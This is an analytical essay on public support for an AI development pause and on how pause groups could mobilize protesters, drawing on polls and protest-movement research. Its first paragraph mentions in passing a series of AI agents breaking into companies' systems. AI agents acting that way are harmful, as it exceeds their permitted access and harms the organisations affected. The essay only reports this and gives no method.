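Support for a pause was about 65% in the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans and 30% in Quinnipiac's, although the two questions described nearly the same policy. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far against a pause in the 11 months between the polls, especially since a series of AI agents broke into companies' systems during that time. More likely, the results differ because Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an alternative, while the Future of Life Institute asked only about a pause. Without a milder option, respondents who want more caution can express it only by supporting a pause.

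The institute's own results fit this explanation. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, which is incompatible with an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have endorsed both positions. They presumably favored caution in general and had not settled on a policy.

Pollsters can also merge the groups by offering too few options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" covers everyone from people who want a few safety tests to people who want a permanent ban. The group Demand Progress went further and put frightening examples into its question. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) records that,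 after hearing about biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail, 63% of 2,000 adults agreed that people could use AI dangerously within a few years.

British answers depend at least as much on what the pollster proposes to ban. The year after the ControlAI poll, ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported that a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported. ITIF is an American think tank that usually argues for light regulation, so its leanings are the opposite of ControlAI's. The two results are still compatible, because most AI research has nothing to do with superintelligence, and only 21% of the British adults in ITIF's poll thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. A pause on frontier models falls between the two proposals, since it would stop some current work but leave most AI research alone.

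Quinnipiac's 30% is the better starting point for counting sympathizers, because those respondents chose stopping over the milder option of slowing down. The figure could still be too high, because the question described stopping only "until their safety can be evaluated." PauseAI wants development to stop until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely, which could take much longer. The figure could also be too low, because the question concerned only American companies. Some people who chose slowing down may have been thinking of China and might support a pause under an international treaty.

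### Where AI ranks among people's concerns

Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns. It is separate from opinion because someone can firmly support a ban on single-use plastics but rarely think about it.

By this measure, AI is a very minor concern in Britain. Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) asked 995 adults for the single most important issue facing the country. Immigration came first with 24%, followed by the economy with 16%. Only five people named AI or technology, which rounds up to 1%.

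In the United States, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest category, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1% in September 2026, compared with 30% for poor leadership and the government. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October.

Questions about the single biggest problem miss lesser concerns, so an issue could be everyone's fifth concern and still get 1%. A longer list gives a fuller picture. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for American voters in spring 2026, but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

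Some concern about AI may also be recorded under other issues. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people in October 2026 to choose as many important issues as they liked, 51% chose employment, up from 30% in mid-2024. Some of them were surely thinking about AI, though the survey can't show how many.

Low salience makes the mobilization potential smaller than the headline figures in two ways. First, people who rarely think about AI have to form an opinion during the interview, largely from the wording of the question, which helps to explain how support for a pause can double between polls. They may drop that opinion at the first objection, for instance that a pause would help China. Second, they have probably never considered how to bring a pause about. They may approve of slowing AI but be puzzled or put off by the idea of marching for it.

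*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when few people care strongly about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy, so broad public support for strict rules gives governments little reason to adopt them.

But an issue can draw large protests even when it matters little to the average person. In the same Gallup table, abortion and the environment also got 1%, and guns got less than half a percent. Gizmodo's article even ranked AI above guns, climate change and abortion in importance to most voters. Americans have held enormous marches about all three because a minority cares about them intensely. Five people out of 995 would correspond to about 270,000 British adults, though with so few respondents, sampling error alone allows anything from about 90,000 to 630,000. Not all of them want a pause, and some may be worried that Britain is falling behind in AI. Still,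 if even a tenth do, deeply concerned supporters of a pause far outnumber the 1,000 or so people who marched in London in November.

Those surveys may also understate current concern. Ipsos interviewed people in early August, before the wave of warnings about AI in September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September.

### Would people protest about AI?

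Almost nobody has measured support for the methods of campaigning for a pause. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wrote in a funding proposal on the grants website Manifund that there was a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and participation, and that virtually no empirical research existed on how to mobilize people around the issue. It proposed to measure, among other things, whether people intend to sign a petition or join a campaign group.

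The closest thing to a survey of willingness to act comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced that a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe had identified five groups "primed for civic action". The announcement does not include a figure for how many would protest, donate or join anything. Its evidence is mostly about worry, such as the finding that people who want more regulation outnumber those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

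Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, also predicted that a single event, such as a scandal or a round of layoffs, could sharply increase public concern. September 2026 was a fair test of this prediction. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups, which supports it, but the San Francisco march that month drew a few dozen people at most.

Even a good survey of willingness to protest would greatly overstate turnout. In the 2022 survey by Mercea and colleagues, people in Britain who were open to protesting outnumbered those who had recently protested by four to one. The gap over a lifetime is smaller, because some of those potential protesters will eventually attend a protest, but the gap for a single protest about one cause must be much larger.

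Actions that take little effort can also fall short of stated support. When 60% of Britons told YouGov they favored a ban on smarter-than-human AI, a British petition for a worldwide moratorium had 48 signatures, according to the Campaign for AI Safety. Hardly anyone can have known about the petition, so the low count is better evidence that it reached few people than that supporters were insincere.

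### Estimates for Britain and the United States

The share of adults who count as sympathizers is the share who want a pause multiplied by the share of those people who accept protest as a means. The second number is mostly guesswork. The best available substitute comes from the survey by Mercea and colleagues, in which 49% of people in the United Kingdom said they had protested or might do so. This measure is strict, because many people approve of marches they would never join. It also covers the whole population, and supporters of a pause may differ.

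They could differ in either direction. People dissatisfied with their government are more open to protest, and many supporters of a pause are presumably dissatisfied. But according to Transformer, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that the group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". This may well be true of the technically minded people who joined the cause early, though they are a tiny part of the 30%. PauseAI's methods are at least mild, since it forbids its members to do anything illegal.

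For the United States, the middle estimate combines Quinnipiac's 30% with the British figure of 49%, because there is no American one. The low estimate assumes that half of the 30% would drop out if they had to consider an open-ended halt and its costs. The high estimate uses the Future of Life Institute's result of 65% without adjustment. It also assumes that 65% of those people are open to protest, as in Italy, which had the highest share of the six countries.

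No comparable British poll has offered several options. If support fell as much there as it did in the United States when respondents could choose slowing down, the 60% who favored a ban on future superintelligence in 2023 would become 28%. The middle estimate is slightly lower, at 25%, because such a ban would restrict less than a halt to current frontier work, and because ITIF found opposition to banning research. It is not lower still because worry has risen since 2023. The low estimate again halves the middle figure for support for the goal, and the high estimate uses the full 60%.

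| Estimate | Want a pause | Of those, accept protest | Sympathizers | Approximate number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, low | 12.5% | 49% | 6% | 3 million |
| UK, middle | 25% | 49% | 12% | 7 million |
| UK, high | 60% | 65% | 39% | 21 million |
| US, low | 15% | 49% | 7% | 20 million |
| US, middle | 30% | 49% | 15% | 40 million |
| US, high | 65% | 65% | 42% | 114 million |

The high estimates are almost certainly too high, because they include people who would drop their support for a pause if they were offered a slowdown instead. The low estimates are more plausible, particularly for Britain. None of the estimates excludes people just because AI ranks low among their concerns. Someone who supports a pause and approves of marches but has more pressing worries counts as a sympathizer who lacks motivation, so excluding them here would count the same loss twice.

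Pollsters could replace most of these assumptions with a single British poll. They would have to offer "slow down" and "stop" as separate answers, then ask the people who chose "stop" whether they approve of marching for it.

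## Being asked to join

Klandermans and Oegema found that none of the people the Dutch peace movement failed to reach in 1983 took part in its demonstration, according to *Patterns of Mobilisation* (2005), a draft chapter by Walgrave and Klandermans. Britain probably has millions of sympathizers of an AI pause, but they can join a march only if an appeal reaches them, and how it reaches them also matters.

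### Notices and requests

A poster and a phone call from a friend are both attempts to mobilize people, but *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) distinguishes hearing about a protest from being asked to join it. People can learn about a march by accident, whereas they are asked only when someone deliberately tries to recruit them.

A news item or a poster addresses everyone who sees it, so nobody is expected to reply. When a friend asks whether you are coming on Saturday, you will say yes or no, or make an excuse. Emails to a mailing list fall in between, because they contain a request but people can delete them without offending anyone.

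Posts in a social media feed mostly just inform people about a protest. In a thesis on a large street demonstration in Taiwan, Hsiao found that people who expressed themselves on social media were more likely to take part, but that getting information there did not predict participation. Hsiao argues that posting made people identify more with the protest, feel more encouraged by friends and believe more in their own power to affect things. If this is right, writing a post about a march may do more to get someone to attend than reading one.

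### Why people say yes to someone they know

Part of the reason is that a friend can say where to meet, how long the march will last and what sort of people go. Passy adds in *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap* that social contacts shape what people believe about a protest just before they decide, such as how many others will come, how risky it is and whether it could succeed. A poster can give the date and place, but people who don't know the organizers have little reason to trust a claim on it that the crowd will be big.

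A friend who asks someone to join a protest is usually also offering to go with them. Few people protest alone. In a 2003 survey of marchers against the Iraq war, 10% had come by themselves, 58% with friends and 42% with family (they could give more than one answer). Someone who reads about a march and likes the idea still has to find a companion or go alone.

Refusing a friend also risks disappointing them, and a close friend is harder to refuse than an acquaintance. *Micromobilization* reports that McAdam and Paulsen (1993) considered friends' approval and disapproval more important than the information they pass on. In the Dutch campaign, too, friends did more than organizations to make people want to go, even though flyers, posters and other formal channels reached more people.

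The same pressure can keep people at home. In McAdam and Paulsen's model, which Passy summarizes, people join only if nobody whose opinion matters to another part of their identity strongly objects. This could make recruiting especially hard for pause groups in San Francisco, where many of the people who know most about AI presumably have friends or colleagues at the companies they would be protesting.

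### How much difference a request makes

Sociologists once explained who joined movements mainly by psychology. In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) combined earlier studies with two sources of their own and argued that disposition was only part of the explanation. Recruits also tended to be close to a movement's members, to have emotional bonds with them and to be free to take part. A movement's growth therefore depended partly on whom its members already knew.

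In *Process and Protest*, Schussman and Soule (2005) used a large American survey from 1990 to compare the effects of being free of commitments, politically engaged and well connected. They found that being asked was the strongest predictor of having protested. Walgrave and Wouters recount that belonging to organizations had only an indirect effect in this study, with members protesting more because they were more likely to be asked.

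This correlation overstates the effect of being asked, because recruiters tend to ask people who are already more likely to attend. Suppose a town has 100 keen sympathizers, 20% of whom will attend a march regardless, and 900 lukewarm ones, 1% of whom will. Activists ask 80 of the keen people and 90 of the lukewarm ones, and their requests have no effect. About 10% of the people they asked will attend, compared with 1.5% of the others, so a survey would show that people who were asked were nearly seven times as likely to go.

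Lim (2010) examined this problem and concluded that requests have an effect, but a smaller one than earlier studies had found. Lim and most of the American studies that Walgrave and Wouters review used the same 1990 survey, so the evidence is narrower than the number of publications implies. The survey also predates social media and nearly all use of the web. A randomized trial would be more convincing. Organizers could phone a random half of their mailing list before a march, send the other half only the usual email, and compare attendance.

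Many people protest without being asked. Verasight's *Two-thirds have never joined a protest and never considered it* reports an October 2024 poll of 1,000 Americans, in which 16% said they had joined at least one protest spontaneously, without a friend or organization recruiting them. Of the 7,490 European demonstrators Walgrave and Wouters studied, 4,417 named someone who had asked them. The other 41% either said nobody had or left the question blank. Schussman and Soule's conclusion that people rarely protest unless someone asks them is therefore too strong, at least for the large demonstrations in the European survey.

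### The neighbors of Three Mile Island

Walsh and Warland designed their Three Mile Island survey to test the economist Mancur Olson's theory of free riding, which holds that most people leave collective work to others because they will share the benefits anyway. But according to a reader's notes on the study, *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (2021), only about a quarter of the residents who shared the local groups' goals but stayed out fitted Olson's description of calculating self-interest.

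The most common reason for staying out was not knowing that the local organizations existed (26%), while 8% said that nobody had invited them. The issue itself was well known. The accident had led to the evacuation of more than 150,000 people, and only 5% of residents were undecided about restarting the plant.

Three times as many people lacked basic information as lacked an invitation, so ordinary publicity could have helped. The 8% who lacked an invitation is probably too low a measure of the value of personal requests, though, because a neighbor at the door might also have persuaded some who thought others could do the job. Even if the groups had reached everyone who agreed with them, and the newcomers had joined at the same rate as those already reached, participation would have risen only from 13% to about 20%.

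Residents who wanted the plant to restart were even less active, and 98% of them joined no organization. They may have felt less need to organize, since they had less to fear. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four protest groups that formed after the accident and found that opponents came to join them by two separate paths.

### Who asks, and whom

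Most research covers only the people who are asked to join. Walgrave and Wouters also studied the people who do the asking, using surveys at 48 demonstrations, mostly large ones, in Europe between 2009 and 2011. Researchers selected marchers at regular intervals along each route and gave them a questionnaire to mail back. About a third returned it. The questions covered who had invited them and which kinds of people they had invited, such as family, friends, colleagues or fellow members of an organization.

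Of the marchers who had been asked to join, 26% asked nobody else, 35% asked one kind of person and the rest asked two or more kinds. The most active recruiters were determined to attend and had decided early. They also tended to be younger, belong to more associations and talk about politics more often. Marchers mostly invited their partners, families and friends. They also tended to invite the same kind of person who had invited them, so someone asked by a colleague was especially likely to ask other colleagues.

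People recruited by a close friend or relative went on to ask fewer kinds of people to join than those recruited by an acquaintance or a fellow member of an organization. Walgrave and Wouters suggest that someone who already has good company for the march has little reason to look for more. They admit that people recruited by acquaintances may instead know more people, which the survey did not measure.

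They simulated two campaigns, each starting with 100 people, to show how much this could matter. Recruitment through family died out after 8 rounds with a crowd of 222. Recruitment through acquaintances and fellow members lasted 27 rounds and produced a crowd of 621.

Both results fit a simple formula. If each new participant brings in R others on average, and R is less than 1, then

crowd = starters / (1 − R)

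R is the number of people each participant asks, multiplied by the share who say yes and come. The simulated crowds imply an R of 0.55 for family and 0.84 for acquaintances. Walgrave and Wouters assumed that half say yes, which is very optimistic. But they also seem to have counted only one person for each category a marcher invited, such as "friends", when the marcher may well have invited five. If each participant asks five people and 10% come, R is 0.5 and the final crowd is twice the number of starters. If 15% come, R is 0.75 and the crowd is four times the number of starters.

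A small improvement can therefore make a large difference if there is time for several rounds of requests. Each round takes a few days, and recruiting ends on the day of the march. Stop the AI Race's rapid-response protest in September 2026 may have drawn so few people partly because friends had no time to ask friends, so the crowd would have been little more than the starters. The weekday morning could explain the low turnout just as well.

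### When news coverage is enough

On February 15, 2003, people in many countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. Belgian researchers had begun to assemble an international network of researchers in December 2002, when the American and British governments made clear that they would go to war (Walgrave and Wagemann 2010). The network surveyed demonstrators in eight countries, and about 5,700 of them named their most important source of information about the march.

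| | All eight countries | United Kingdom | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, radio or newspapers | 30% | 10% | 18% | 56% |
| Family, friends, school or work | 29% | 16% | 37% | 24% |
| Ads, flyers, posters, websites or mailing lists | 32% | 69% | 37% | 15% |
| An organization | 9% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| No ties to the organizers | 51% | 62% | 62% | 45% |

The last row comes from a separate question. Half of the marchers neither belonged to an organizing group nor knew anyone who did, so the organizers' networks could not have produced these crowds. In Spain, most marchers learned of the demonstration from the mass media. In Britain, the main sources were also impersonal, but the survey grouped posters and flyers with websites and mailing lists, so it can't show which of them worked.

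Personal requests may still have mattered. These figures show only how people heard about the march, and someone who heard about it on television could still have gone because a sister suggested it. Nine in ten came with somebody else. The media probably spread the news to millions of households, where people then asked each other to go.

Such mobilization is unusual. *Patterns of Mobilisation* compares the Iraq march in Brussels with six other Belgian demonstrations, grouping marchers by both their ties to the organizers and how they heard about the event. At the Iraq march, 49% were in the most open category, meaning they had few or no ties and had heard through public channels. The share was 21% at an anti-globalization protest, 15% at an anti-racism march and less than 1% at a demonstration by social-sector workers. Since all seven demonstrations were in Belgium, the issue must have made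 much of the difference.

Walgrave and Klandermans expected open mobilization to work when most of the public already agrees and the media are sympathetic. People are then so eager to protest that they need little more than a time and a place. Their other example is Belgium's White March, the largest demonstration in the country's history, for which the media did much of the mobilizing. Across the eight countries in the Iraq survey, public channels also tended to matter more where opposition to the war was stronger. With so few countries, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible and fits the Belgian comparison.

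An AI pause does not yet meet these conditions. Support for it shrinks when people can choose a slowdown instead, and few people rank AI among their main concerns. The alarming news of September 2026 brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups but no crowds of similar size. News coverage may be more useful to such a cause for collecting names than for drawing crowds directly, since organizers can then invite those people to the next march.

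### How pause groups recruit

At the San Francisco march of March 2026, "virtually everyone was there because they had a personal connection" to another marcher, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account by one of the speakers. The organizers had also handed out flyers and promoted the event. The speaker compared turnout to getting people to watch your band at a local bar, where the audience at first is whichever friends and friends of friends you can drag along.

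This was one participant's impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed the crowd. Marchers who knew each other also hadn't necessarily asked each other to come. People who worry about AI in the Bay Area often know each other through work, parties or online forums, so two friends could each have decided to go independently. Still, flyers evidently brought in few strangers. The observation also fits a finding by Kriesi (1988), reported in *Micromobilization*, about another Dutch campaign against cruise missiles. Where local organizations were weak, participants came mainly through countercultural networks. The AI safety community may play a similar role in San Francisco.

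According to the same essay, most of these marchers had stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's, and timing and branding may have made the difference. If so, their friendships already existed but had produced little turnout before. Someone still has to use such ties to invite people to a protest they want to join.

PauseAI has built its strategy on research about social ties. It argues that people are far more likely to join a movement when someone they trust already has, citing Snow and colleagues and McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. The federation therefore wants its organizers to train further organizers, who will found new groups and train others in turn. In Germany, for example, an experienced volunteer travels to a new city, helps the local volunteers publicize and run their first event, and then brings the group into a monthly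 call with other groups.

PauseAI reasons that a demanding public stance spreads only when people hear about it repeatedly from several trusted contacts, whereas small actions can spread through acquaintances. That makes sense for finding chapter leaders, but an afternoon's march is closer to a small action, and Walgrave and Wouters' results suggest relying less on close friends to recruit marchers. Bringing a spouse probably adds one marcher, but bringing someone from a choir or a union branch may reach a whole new set of people.

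PauseAI also says that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, although some chapters can cope. It said this in mid-2026 while appealing for donations, so it had a reason to stress that money was the only thing missing. The claim is still plausible, because PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 across more than 15 countries. Its local groups also often depended on one or two people, so a group could collapse when one of them moved away.

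A shortage of people to train volunteers limits a march only indirectly, however. Marchers need no training or assigned role, even if a thousand extra people turn up. But a newcomer who never hears back from a local group is unlikely to invite anyone else.

### How many people a pause group can ask

We can roughly estimate how many people were asked to join the London march of November 2026. PauseAI UK could email the people who had signed up, and marchers could ask people they knew.

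Reports of "tens of thousands" of sign-ups in September imply a mailing list of 20,000 to 90,000, if everyone who signed up agreed to receive emails. The number of personal requests is harder to estimate. PauseAI has described its community as "thousands of supporters and volunteers" worldwide, including the members of the chat server where it began. The middle estimate below uses the highest count of the London crowd, 1,000, and assumes that three-quarters of the marchers asked somebody, as in the European survey. It also assumes that each of those who did asked seven people, which is a guess. The high estimate doubles the number of people asking, to allow for volunteers who invited others but did not march.

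| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who asked someone | 400 | 750 | 1,500 |
| People each of them asked | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Personal requests | 1,200 | 5,250 | 15,000 |
| People on the mailing list | 20,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Total asked | About 21,000 | About 55,000 | 105,000 |
| Share of 7 million British sympathizers | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Even the high figure is too high, because it counts some people more than once. Friends in the same circle ask the same people, many of whom are already on the mailing list. If Britain has only 3 million sympathizers, the share rises to 3.5% at most, so more than 96% of them probably received no request to attend, by email or in person. Many more sympathizers will have seen a news report or a post about the march than were asked to attend, but no poll has measured how many.

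Personal requests make up less than a tenth of the middle estimate of the total but may have produced much of the crowd. If one in ten of the 5,250 people asked personally had said yes, they would have accounted for about half of the 1,000 marchers. The 50,000 emails could then have brought in at most the other half, a response rate of less than 1%. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that organizers could use the mailing list to encourage people to invite their friends. If a tenth of the people on the list each asked three friends, they would make 15,000 personal requests, nearly three times the 5,250 in the middle estimate.

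Movements have also grown quickly by recruiting whole groups at once. *Micromobilization* recounts that early civil rights organizations in the American South had too few members to hold mass protests. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 succeeded in part because local ministers led it and turned regular church meetings into mass meetings, where people who already knew and trusted each other were asked together to take part.

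Pause groups have begun to find such partners, but so far with little visible effect on turnout. The nurses' union and other partners of the October 2026 walkout did not draw much of a crowd in San Francisco, though it is unclear how many of them asked their members to come. Getting union representatives to talk to nurses on every ward takes weeks, much longer than the afternoon a union needs to add its name to a web page.

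## What makes a sympathizer want to attend

A sympathizer who has heard about a march still has to decide whether it is worth going. The best-known explanation for why most people won't go is free riding, from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If governments agreed to an AI pause, everyone would get whatever safety it brought, whether or not they had marched.

Wanting a pause badly does little to change this. Suppose a supporter would pay £10,000 for a pause, and going to a march costs them £50 in fares and lost leisure. On selfish grounds, they should go only if one extra marcher raises the chance of a pause by at least 1 in 200, which nobody believes. Someone who expects to die without a pause might value it at £2 million, but their presence would still have to raise the chance by at least 1 in 40,000.

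An altruist needs a much smaller chance of making a difference to justify attending. If the same person values each of the world's 8 billion other people a thousandth as much as themselves, the stakes are 8 million times higher, and a 1 in 320 billion chance is enough. Hardly anyone decides this way, and an altruist would also have to consider whether they could do more good with the afternoon. But free riding is mainly a problem among supporters who want a pause for their own benefit, and many people who campaign against human extinction are also motivated by concern for others.

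Olson thought that self-interested people contribute only if they get something that free riders don't. Klandermans's examples are a popular band, a T-shirt or a train ticket to the city where the protest is. The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected in 1980 that somebody has to pay for the T-shirts, and the theory doesn't explain why that person doesn't free-ride too. The theory also explains why most people stay home much better than it explains why some march.

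Klandermans adds that committed activists often know others benefit from their work without helping, and carry on because they think nobody else will do it. This reasoning makes sense for an organizer, because the march might not happen without them, but an ordinary marcher who expects nobody else to come has a reason to stay home.

### Why small protests tend to stay small

In 1984, Klandermans proposed a fuller account of how people weigh up a protest:

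willingness = (value of the goal × expected chance of success) + social rewards + personal rewards

Social rewards are the reactions a person expects from friends, family and colleagues. Personal rewards are whatever else that person alone gains or loses by going, such as an enjoyable day out or the price of a ticket. Either can be negative. Because the first term is a product, it is zero for supporters who think a protest is hopeless, however much they want a pause. They might still go to see their friends.

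A protest can succeed without winning its full demand, but even partial success is more likely if many others come. People's guesses about the size of the crowd can therefore be self-fulfilling. In a simple example, 1,000 sympathizers have all received an invitation. Each values the goal at 20 points and expects social and personal benefits worth 3 points. The burden of attending ranges evenly from 0 to 20 points, because some live around the corner and others face a long train ride. Each person goes if the benefits exceed the burden, so total benefits of 4 points would bring out a fifth of them.

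| Crowd they expect | Chance of success they expect | Value of that chance (out of 20) | Total benefits | Crowd that comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 300 | 10% | 2 | 5 | 250 |
| 400 | 20% | 4 | 7 | 350 |
| 450 | 30% | 6 | 9 | 450 |
| 500 | 40% | 8 | 11 | 550 |
| 650 | 50% | 10 | 13 | 650 |

The same sympathizers, with the same opinions and the same drawbacks to attending, will produce a march of 200 if everyone expects 200 people and a march of 650 if everyone expects 650. If people expect each march to be as big as the last one, turnout that starts a little below 450 will shrink to 200 over successive marches, and turnout that starts a little above 450 will grow to 650.

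Fairly small rewards can get a movement out of this trap. If a band or the chance to see friends added another 2 points for everyone, each figure in the last column would rise by 100. Turnout would exceed expectations in every row, and even a movement that began with 200 marchers would grow past 650.

A strict free rider would react the opposite way to a big expected crowd, staying home because others will do the work. Some people surely do this when a demonstration is expected to be very large. It probably matters little for AI pause marches, where the expected turnout is too small for anyone to conclude that the cause has enough help.

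Sympathizers in San Francisco have had little reason to expect a big crowd since the tiny rally of September 2026. In London, PauseAI UK's claim that its protests double every seven months may help draw people even if the figure is doubtful, because anyone who believes it will expect the next march to be bigger.

Before the San Francisco march of July 11, 2026, a supporter posted an appeal to the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and others who try to prevent AI catastrophes. The supporter promised a crowd of hundreds and suggested that employees of AI companies agree with their coworkers to go only if enough of them did, which removes the risk of being the only one there. The marchers wanted a similar conditional promise from the companies.

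A larger expected crowd helps only if people think that crowds achieve something, and most people in Britain doubt it. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers et al., 2026) reports that 73% think protest rarely or never makes a difference, although 83% agree that everyone should be able to protest about issues they care about. Many people evidently approve of protest without expecting it to achieve much, and for them the first term of the formula is close to zero.

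Doubts that a pause is achievable may put off sympathizers less than doubts about protest in general. In 2024, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and include many AI safety researchers, debated PauseAI online. One critic put its chance of winning a literal pause at about zero, but thought the protests might slightly help build a broader movement against dangerous AI. People who protested in The Hague in 1983 had similarly limited hopes.

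### Group identity and anger

Many marchers give up more for a protest than they get out of it, and their goals may be decades away. Klandermans and other researchers therefore proposed that people also protest to express their views and as members of a group they value. The more strongly farmers identify with other farmers, for example, the more a farmers' protest appeals to them. Klandermans considers the evidence for this link overwhelming, though some of the link must come from people starting to identify with others after marching with them.

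The AI pause movement has no obvious equivalent of the farmers. Its supporters want to protect everyone, and few people join a protest because they identify with humanity as a whole. Narrower identities do draw some people. The picture-book illustrators Transformer met at the February 2026 march in London had come as artists, and one had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything".

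The AI safety community also has a strong group identity, but many of its members belong to the technology industry too. Klandermans notes that people feel pulled in both directions when two groups they identify with are on opposite sides of a dispute. But a study of migrants by Klandermans and colleagues found that, among those dissatisfied with their situation, people who identified with both their ethnic group and their country were more likely to take part in collective action. They may have felt entitled to make demands of a country they considered their own. A safety researcher at an AI company could feel the same way about the company.

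Anger strengthens all of these motives, while fear tends to weaken them. Psychologists class anger as an approach emotion, which moves people towards confrontation, and fear as an avoidance emotion. Van Zomeren and colleagues showed in 2004 that anger was an important motive for protest among disadvantaged groups. In the study of migrants, those who felt able to make a difference were angrier and less afraid. Anger was associated with taking part, and fear with staying out.

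These findings are awkward for a movement whose central argument is that everyone may die. That argument is frightening, and people who see nothing they can do about it are more likely to put it out of mind than to get angry. To get angry, people also need someone to blame, and it helps to have a victim. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement. The article recalls how activists rallied around the arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police had wrongly identified with facial recognition software. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the pause movement has no comparable victim. The heads of AI companies are potential culprits, and speakers at pause marches often attack them, but some of the movement's supporters dislike this.

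### Supporters who dislike the rest of the crowd

One first-time protester at the February march in London believed that AI companies were close to building superintelligence, that it would kill everyone, and that the companies should stop. The protester liked PauseAI's placards and enjoyed walking with people who shared this fear. But apart from the risk of extinction, they expected AI to do a lot of good, and the event seemed to them like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. One speaker attacked monopolies, and another complained that nuclear reactors would power data centers. The protester felt insulted when the crowd chanted that "techbros" should go back to the basement.

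They might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked. They would be glad to have gone and added one to the headcount if journalists reported a march about extinction, and sorry if the reports were about billionaires. A joint march makes the first term of Klandermans's formula harder to work out, because attending helps several causes at once and a supporter may think some of them do harm.

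Other people at the march were less troubled. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the loss of focus was a minor drawback compared with the benefit of a bigger crowd. The partnership almost certainly did make the crowd bigger. If each group brought about 150 people, as PauseAI UK believes, the partnership increased turnout unless it drove away at least 150 PauseAI supporters. Whether the partnership increased the number of marchers who want a pause is less clear. Another marcher guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI, which would also explain the tone of the speeches.

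Organizers can easily fix some of these irritants. After the march, PauseAI UK's supporters argued at length in their group chat about the word "techbro", and those who wanted to drop it seem to have won. It would be harder to stop protests from feeling left-wing to people who aren't left-wing, although American conservatives do march in large numbers for a cause of their own, as in the annual March for Life against abortion.

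In the 2024 debate, some people who took AI risk seriously had deeper reasons for not endorsing PauseAI. One feared that mass campaigning would crowd out careful thinking, as when environmentalists worked against their own aims by opposing nuclear power, and argued that experts and insiders had achieved more than crowds on complicated technical problems. Another thought that much of the danger came from hobbyists and independent researchers, whom a pause aimed at large companies would not stop, and that governments would need powerful AI to defend people against its misuse. A PauseAI supporter replied that anyone who will protest only alongside reasonable, well-informed people who agree with them is in effect choosing small protests.

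That reply works better against the first critic than the second. People who think a pause would backfire, or who reject street protest as a method, are outside the mobilization potential, and friendlier company would not bring them to a march. The first-time marcher accepts both the goal and the method, so PauseAI could probably keep that person by choosing different speakers.

The appeal before the July march dealt with more personal worries about how attending would look. It answered five objections: attending could hurt readers' job prospects at an AI company, seem like a protest against their own employer, put them in photographs, expose them to charges of hypocrisy, or associate them with a radical crowd. The appeal replied that California law gives employees some protection and that nobody stands out among hundreds of people. It deliberately avoided the debate about whether protests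 work, so its list of objections isn't evidence that people worry more about reputation than about futility.

A reader who had been to PauseAI UK protests said they had once had similar fears, including about what others would think of "the kind of person" who goes to protests. They went anyway, met people whose thinking they respected and found it a good way to spend a Saturday. In Klandermans's terms, they expected a negative social reward and got a positive one. If this is common, the first protest is the hardest to get someone to attend. But people who had a miserable time are less likely to reply to an appeal like this one.

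These posts all come from a very unusual group. Its members write long essays about AI risk, and many had worried about extinction for years before anyone asked them to march. Their reasons do not represent the public's. Most people have no career at an AI company to protect, and many would welcome a speech against monopolies.

### Which messages lead people to act

Experiments give a better idea of what might motivate everyone else. In a funding application on Manifund, Social Change Lab proposed recruiting about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States for experiments on mobilization around AI. Each experiment would have eight conditions and compare harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction. The researchers planned to record actions as well as intentions, and acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment might fail outside it.

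*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that the British trial involved 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

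The ranking is informative, but the gaps between scores are hard to interpret. The top score is exactly 100, so the index has presumably been rescaled, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that a seventh as many people would act. The petition result is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. If there were eight groups, as originally planned, each had about 430 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 6 percentage points between two of them. The petition also asked for regulation, which is far more popular than a pause.

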